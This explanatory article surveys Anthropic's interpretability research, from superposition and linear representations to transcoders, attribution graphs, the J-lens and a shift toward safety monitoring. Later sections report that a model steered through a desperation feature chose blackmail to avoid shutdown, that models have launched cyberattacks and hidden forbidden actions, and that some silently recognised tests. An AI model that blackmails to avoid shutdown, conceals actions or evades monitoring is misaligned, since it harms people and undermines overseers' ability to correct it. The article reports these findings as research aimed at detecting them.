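The correct feature gets the highest score each time, and multiplying all the scores by 100 raises its probability to nearly 100%. This contradicts the linear representation hypothesis, because doubling the activation for A produces B instead of a stronger A. Anthropic considered this even harder to work with than superposition and advised against methods that encourage it. The neuron appeared only in a model that the researchers had deliberately limited, so it isn't evidence that ordinary language models encode information this way.

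### What counts as a linear representation?

Many experiments support the hypothesis that networks use linear representations. The first issue singled out the study of the Othello model, in which early evidence seemed to contradict the hypothesis until Neel Nanda found that the model represented the board linearly.

In July 2024, prompted by work by Engels and colleagues on features with several dimensions, Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run two claims together. One is that each feature is a single direction. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and Olah thought this was much the more important. It has two parts:

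- **Composition as addition:** the network represents several features together by adding up their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** making a feature's vector longer makes the feature stronger without changing its meaning.

A feature can meet both conditions and still have more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle, where the direction from the center determines the day and the distance determines its intensity. If the model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, Anthropic would count that as some evidence for one continuous feature (a feature manifold) instead of seven separate ones. The "diplomacy" neuron fails the second condition because scaling it changes what it represents.

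Earlier evidence for linear representations still counts under the new definition, because researchers usually test for one fixed meaning, such as Tuesday, which still corresponds to one direction. If features turned out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work could adapt with little change, but if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear, the field would have to go "back to the drawing board". Olah was not at all confident that the new definitions would last either.

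The team had first looked at feature manifolds in May 2023. Image models have to represent curves at every orientation, which they could do with two neurons, for the sine and cosine of the angle. But Cammarata and colleagues had earlier found about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of angles. To see why a network might do this, Olah and Joshua Batson arranged a large number of features around a circle. Each data point had an angle θ and a strength *m*, and the feature at angle φ had the value

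m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

or zero if φ was more than 90° × ℓ away from θ. The length scale ℓ determines how finely the model has to distinguish angles. With ℓ = 1, a feature 60° away from θ is active at half strength, and with ℓ = ½ it is not active at all.

The researchers called the outcome "emergent discretization", meaning that separate units arise from a continuous range, and speculated that this might be what people mean by features. They described the results as extremely preliminary. The discretization at the smallest length scale may have been another training failure.

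The 2024 essay also warned that researchers could miss part of a manifold's structure if they plot only the few dimensions with the most variation and dismiss the rest as noise. Neighboring points on a manifold have almost parallel vectors, but the model may need to distinguish them more sharply than that allows. It could do so by bending the manifold through extra dimensions, which such plots would leave out.

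### Superposition in the weights

If features overlap, the connections between them must overlap too. In the first issue, Olah imagined ideal weights connecting each feature in one layer to each feature in the next, and worked out how they interfere when both layers are in superposition. The interference between two connections is the overlap of their input features multiplied by the overlap of their output features.

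The three directions in the plane from the first section, which overlap by −0.5, show the effect. Suppose that both layers use these directions and that the ideal network has a single connection of strength 1, from feature 1 to feature 1. Someone who reads the strength of all nine possible connections from the actual weights gets:

- 1 for the true connection
- −0.5 for the four connections that share one end with it
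- (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for the four that share neither

Eight of the nine connections are false by-products of the overlap. In a large model, such connections would be far weaker but far more numerous, so researchers tracing a computation through the weights need a way to tell them from the true ones. Interference between features always seemed harmful to Olah, but connections appeared able to help each other. In the example, adding a second true connection, from feature 2 to feature 2, would raise the readings for both true connections from 1 to 1.25.

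### The "dark matter" of neural networks

By July 2024, the team had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In Anthropic's notes for that month, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Now he saw several others, which he thought researchers could work on in parallel, whereas superposition had often blocked the work that came after it.

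Another of his essays in the same issue is about features too rare to extract. The 13 million features the team had found included some for San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighborhood presumably contains at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, so the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, or more than a billion. Claude could also say who Olah was, but the team was a long way from finding a feature for him.

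Olah compared such features to dark matter, which astronomers detect only by its influence. They could be the great majority of features, and without much more efficient methods, those rarer than some limit may be impossible to find. He suggested studying them indirectly.

The estimate depends on a model having a separate feature for each thing it has learned about. A model could instead represent an intersection by combining the features for its two streets, and it would then need far fewer features. The essay doesn't establish how much of a model's knowledge is represented this way.

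### Goodfire's challenge

In an April 2024 essay, Tom Henighan wrote that experiments "may very well" disprove the superposition hypothesis one day. He compared it to the theory of caloric, which wrongly held that heat is a fluid. Yet Sadi Carnot used that theory to develop the Carnot cycle, which is still the basis of the theory of heat engines. Henighan suggested that superposition might likewise be "correct enough" to produce useful safety methods and some lasting knowledge.

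Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire, who helped build the original case for superposition, made the most direct attack on it so far in October 2026. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

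Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new model's. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

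Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. (A neuron in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a pole.) He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

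The following month, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When the Goodfire team set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

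AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text 95% of the time. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. However, random text is an easy comparison, and telling the right passages from near misses would be harder.

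Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. The neurons in all the layers write to it, and it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so their output directions have to overlap. Goodfire's evidence mainly concerns whether researchers need to break neurons down into separate features.

Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the answer. It sells interpretability products, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with it about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had previously backed the method it now criticizes. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed "breakthrough results"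 in resolving superposition with SAEs.

Other researchers were divided. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, while Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

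The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026, on LessWrong), tested Goodfire's sparsity result on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use a mixture of experts. A complete explanation of one prediction would therefore involve more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron was easy to interpret.

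inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure left out an expert that is always active. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. None of this tests Cammarata's claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different concern, about the text on which researchers test neurons. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may be less predictable in unfamiliar situations, and people turned to interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behavior in those situations.

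Some support for Goodfire has come from Anthropic's own fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. For any given neuron, this is always a multiple of one fixed vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron helps produce "John" for two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

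*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods and didn't require learning a dictionary first.

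## How did the Updates move from features to circuits and safety work?

Researchers used to find the circuit behind a behavior by collecting hundreds or thousands of examples of it, then removing or replacing the model's components one at a time to see which mattered. In March 2024, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones of Anthropic tried a shortcut that used features and a single sentence.

### One sentence about Michael Jordan

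The sentence was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier studied how models complete it, using the names of about 1,500 athletes. The Anthropic researchers took an 18-layer model and an SAE trained on its residual stream at layer 9. For each feature at the token "Jordan", they computed an attribution score:

attrᵢ = aᵢ (dᵢ · ∇ₓL)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its dictionary direction. L is the model's logit, or next-word score, for "basketball" minus its logit for "golf". The gradient ∇ₓL measures how L responds to small changes in the residual stream at "Jordan". If a feature has an activation of 4, and moving one unit along its direction raises L by 0.5, its attribution is 2. Comparing two sports leaves out features that favor sports in general.

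One feature clearly ranked first, and the text that activated it most strongly included "layup", "half-court" and "point guard", so the model had connected Jordan with basketball by layer 9. The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams.

Some features that respond to the ends of names, such as "Priest" in "Judas Priest", also scored highly for Jordan and Ruth, but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model recognizes Serena Williams by her first name alone but relies on the full names of the other two. They tested this by changing a few athletes' surnames to Smith. The model still named the right sport in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had scored low, and did worse in the others.

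The researchers next looked for the attention heads that turn the basketball feature into the word "basketball". They passed the feature's direction through each head's OV circuit, then through the model's output step, and measured how much the result favored "basketball" over "golf". Many heads had a large effect, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads produced baseball words from the baseball feature and tennis words from the tennis feature, so they seem to extract whichever sport is present. This calculation covers only what the heads copy and doesn't explain why they attend to "Jordan".

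Attribution is also only an estimate. Activation patching is more direct. It replaces one component's activation and reruns the rest of the model, so testing 1,000 neurons takes 1,000 runs. Attribution needs one forward and one backward run for all of them, but it assumes that the model's output changes in proportion to the change in activation, however large that change is. In the same issue, Anthropic reviewed work by Kramár and colleagues that corrects some of the resulting errors.

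Removing a component can also mislead, because the rest of the model may compensate. The issue also covers work by Rushing and Nanda, who traced part of this "self-repair" to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When several components push toward the same word, removing one shortens the residual stream vector, and the rescaling then amplifies the others. LayerNorm accounted for about 30% of the self-repair on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest.

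### From transcoders to attribution graphs

MLP layers were harder to trace than attention heads because how a neuron responds to one feature depends on everything else in its input. In March 2024, Anthropic reviewed a study of an Othello model in which He and colleagues got around this by holding the neurons' gates fixed as they were on one example, so each explanation holds only for that example. They could then see, for instance, that a feature for the owner of one square depended on three earlier features all being present.

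Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a way to replace the neurons instead. Unlike an SAE, these new networks took in activations at one point in the model and predicted those at a later point. The team tried three versions:

- from the input of the MLP neurons' activation function to its output
- from the residual stream before an MLP layer to the layer's output
- from the residual stream before an attention layer to the layer's output

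The second version is what researchers now call a transcoder. The first two versions produced interpretable features, though the team couldn't yet say whether those features were better or worse than an ordinary SAE's. The team had barely begun work on the attention version and was unsure how to make it sparse.

The main benefit was for circuits. A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder weights, eⱼ, and writes to it along its decoder direction, dᵢ. The direct connection from an earlier feature *i* to a later feature *j* is therefore

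wᵢⱼ = eⱼ · dᵢ

This is a single number, called a virtual weight, that stays the same for every input. Multiplying it by the earlier feature's activation gives that feature's contribution to the later one, before the later feature's ReLU.

A feature can persist in the residual stream through many layers, and a separate SAE for each layer will learn a separate copy. Crosscoders, introduced in October 2024, avoid this duplication by sharing features across layers. The cross-layer transcoder of March 2025 combines transcoders and crosscoders. Each of its features reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-identical features.

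The nodes of the resulting attribution graphs are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the likely next words, and each connection has an attribution. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) lists such hidden multi-step reasoning among the team's main results, along with planning in poetry and circuits shared between languages. The team changed features in the real model to test whether the answer changed as expected from the graphs.

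The graphs leave out much of what attention does. The method treats the attention patterns from the model's run as fixed, so a graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to those positions. This gap, which also appears in the Michael Jordan example, matters most when the hard part of a task is choosing where to attend. The team later published a way to trace attention scores back to pairs of features.

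Each graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. In April 2024, Anthropic had reviewed work by Marks and colleagues that used error nodes with SAEs, and noted that these nodes make the account complete but are hard to interpret. Even a dictionary with no features would give a sparse circuit, made up entirely of error nodes.

A transcoder may even match a layer's output perfectly and still compute it differently. Suppose a layer passes on three numbers independently, and usually only one of them is above zero, but the input (1, 1, 1) is also common. A faithful transcoder uses three features, each with an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 3. It could instead learn a special feature for (1, 1, 1), with a direction of length 1 and an activation of √3, and keep the other features off for that input. The output is the same, but the penalty is only about 1.73,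 so training would favor this solution. A graph would then show a memorized special case that the layer doesn't have. Anthropic published a toy model of this kind of failure in 2025.

### Do features change what the model does?

In April 2024, Jack Lindsey found that removing or doubling a feature affected a small model's predictions more than chance would suggest. As Anthropic acknowledged, comparing features with random changes of the same size is a weak test. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and SAE features probably lie mostly in the directions that matter. Lindsey therefore also used stricter controls, and described features as high-leverage "levers" on the model's output. His results were averages, so they don't show which features matter for a particular answer.

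In the same issue, Anthropic proposed training features on their effects as well as their causes. Looking back toward the input, a feature represents something. Looking forward toward the output, it acts. An ordinary SAE takes only the first role into account. The proposed loss was

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ| + α Σ |fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇ₓL)| + β |(x − x̂) · ∇ₓL|

where L is now the language model's own loss. The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE. The third adds up the sizes of the same attribution scores as in the Michael Jordan example, so it pushes the SAE to explain each prediction with few features. The fourth penalizes errors that affect the prediction. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the features seemed about as good as ordinary ones. The team didn't regard this as settling the matter and invited others to take it up.

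The May 2026 issue shows that reading a feature's top examples may not reveal how it affects a model's answer. When Anthropic asked a model for the color of grass, two cross-layer transcoder features about green were active on the same word. Both were in the middle layers, had similar top examples, and promoted similar output words. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

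Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner found that the two features differ in the later features they connect to. They ranked these later features by TWERA, which is virtual weight adjusted for how often the connected features are active together. The adjustment gives less importance to connections the model rarely uses. The first feature connected mostly to features for hexadecimal color codes, and the second connected to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". As expected from these connections, suppressing the first feature did change the answer when the model was asked for the hex code for green. It gave 0000FF, which is blue, instead of 00FF00.

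To test the idea more widely, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
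|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the top examples, the usual basis for naming a feature, was thus only slightly better than guessing. With all three kinds of information, the right feature in a group of five would rank about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 by chance. There were only ten groups, and the researchers had chosen them to be difficult, so the results don't describe features in general.

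The same issue applies the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Anthropic compared several features related to desperation. Only one connected to features that suggest experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Strengthening that one made the model choose blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. A feature that fires on talk of desperation would be much less useful for monitoring a model than one linked to acting on it.

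### The July 2023 list and the short studies

Such tests go back to a list of safety questions that Olah and Jermyn had drawn up in July 2023, when the team had no features for any large model. Anthropic divided the list into mechanisms that a model might have and behaviors that people had already seen. Besides planning, lying and reasoning about the user, the possible mechanisms included:

- **High-level actions:** features that trigger behavior lasting over many tokens.
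- **Personas:** how the model keeps track of the character it is playing, and what makes it switch.
- **Situational awareness:** whether the model knows that it is a model, how it was trained, and that people can modify it or turn it off.

The behaviors included jailbreaks, in-context learning and signs of instrumental reasoning, such as evasive answers to safety testers. The team also wanted to explain why training with human feedback works. It was unclear whether this training creates new circuits or brings out abilities and personalities that the model already has.

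Several short studies from 2025 took up items on the list. The April issue examined why a jailbreak can get past a model's safety training. Anthropic called Kauvar's August study of personas a "circuit vignette". It described the September study of in-context learning, by Jermyn and Wes Gurnee, as a follow-up to the March work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The November note on harm pressure also concerned safety.

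Two other studies had less to do with safety. The October study, by Julius Tarng and colleagues at Anthropic, found features that respond to the same visual idea in ordinary text, in drawings made of keyboard characters, and in SVG, a code for describing images.

In July, Olah rewrote part of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in terms of features. In 2021 the team couldn't extract features, so it inferred what attention heads do from the eigenvalues of their weight matrices. The new account describes directly how heads transform features. If X is a feature, a copying head turns X into "say X", and a previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". An induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, uses both. When the current token is X, it attends to a position whose previous token was X and copies the token there. Anthropic explained that the positive eigenvalues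 found in 2021 were a sign of this one-to-one matching between features.

The July issue also reviews SAEs trained on models of proteins and DNA. One feature responded to a protein pattern called a Nudix box, but also fired on a protein whose entry in the Swiss-Prot database didn't mention one. The researchers checked other sources and found that the protein did contain the pattern and the database entry was incomplete. Anthropic saw this as an example of using interpretability as a microscope, to learn about the world from what a model has learned.

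### Reading the model's intermediate layers

The tool in the October 2026 issue is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, without using a learned dictionary or tracing a circuit. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing. The J-lens accounts for those layers with Jacobians, tables of how much each output changes with each input. Averaging them over many token positions gives one linear map for each layer.

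Some positions have very noisy gradients that spoil this average. The J++ lens, a project led by Kola Ayonrinde in the fellows program, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes. Anthropic reported that it revealed the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

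It is less clear how well the original J-lens works on smaller models. According to *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, it performed worse than the logit lens on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are tiny by today's standards, so they may lack the kind of internal reasoning that the J-lens is meant to reveal. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a more basic limitation, that the lens can find the variables a model uses but reveals little about how the model computes them.

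### The change of priorities

Safety work has replaced complete reverse-engineering as the team's main aim. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that this work is meant to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team monitors models for unstated misaligned intentions and looks for the causes of unwanted behavior.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking internally, monitors will have to inspect activations.

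Another reason is that models have already misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including by launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Investigating these cases often means asking what the model was "thinking", or what in its situation drove the decision. The team also wants to predict how training will shape later models' alignment.

In an earlier example of this work, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. This is a form of the situational awareness on the 2023 list, and the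 researchers found it without first mapping a circuit. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, they checked their findings by other methods.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress on tasks with testable results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda's first example of influential work was Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being tested.

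Anthropic's team still does basic research. Lindsey lists the science of how models think and generalize among the team's current directions, but the team now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest components.
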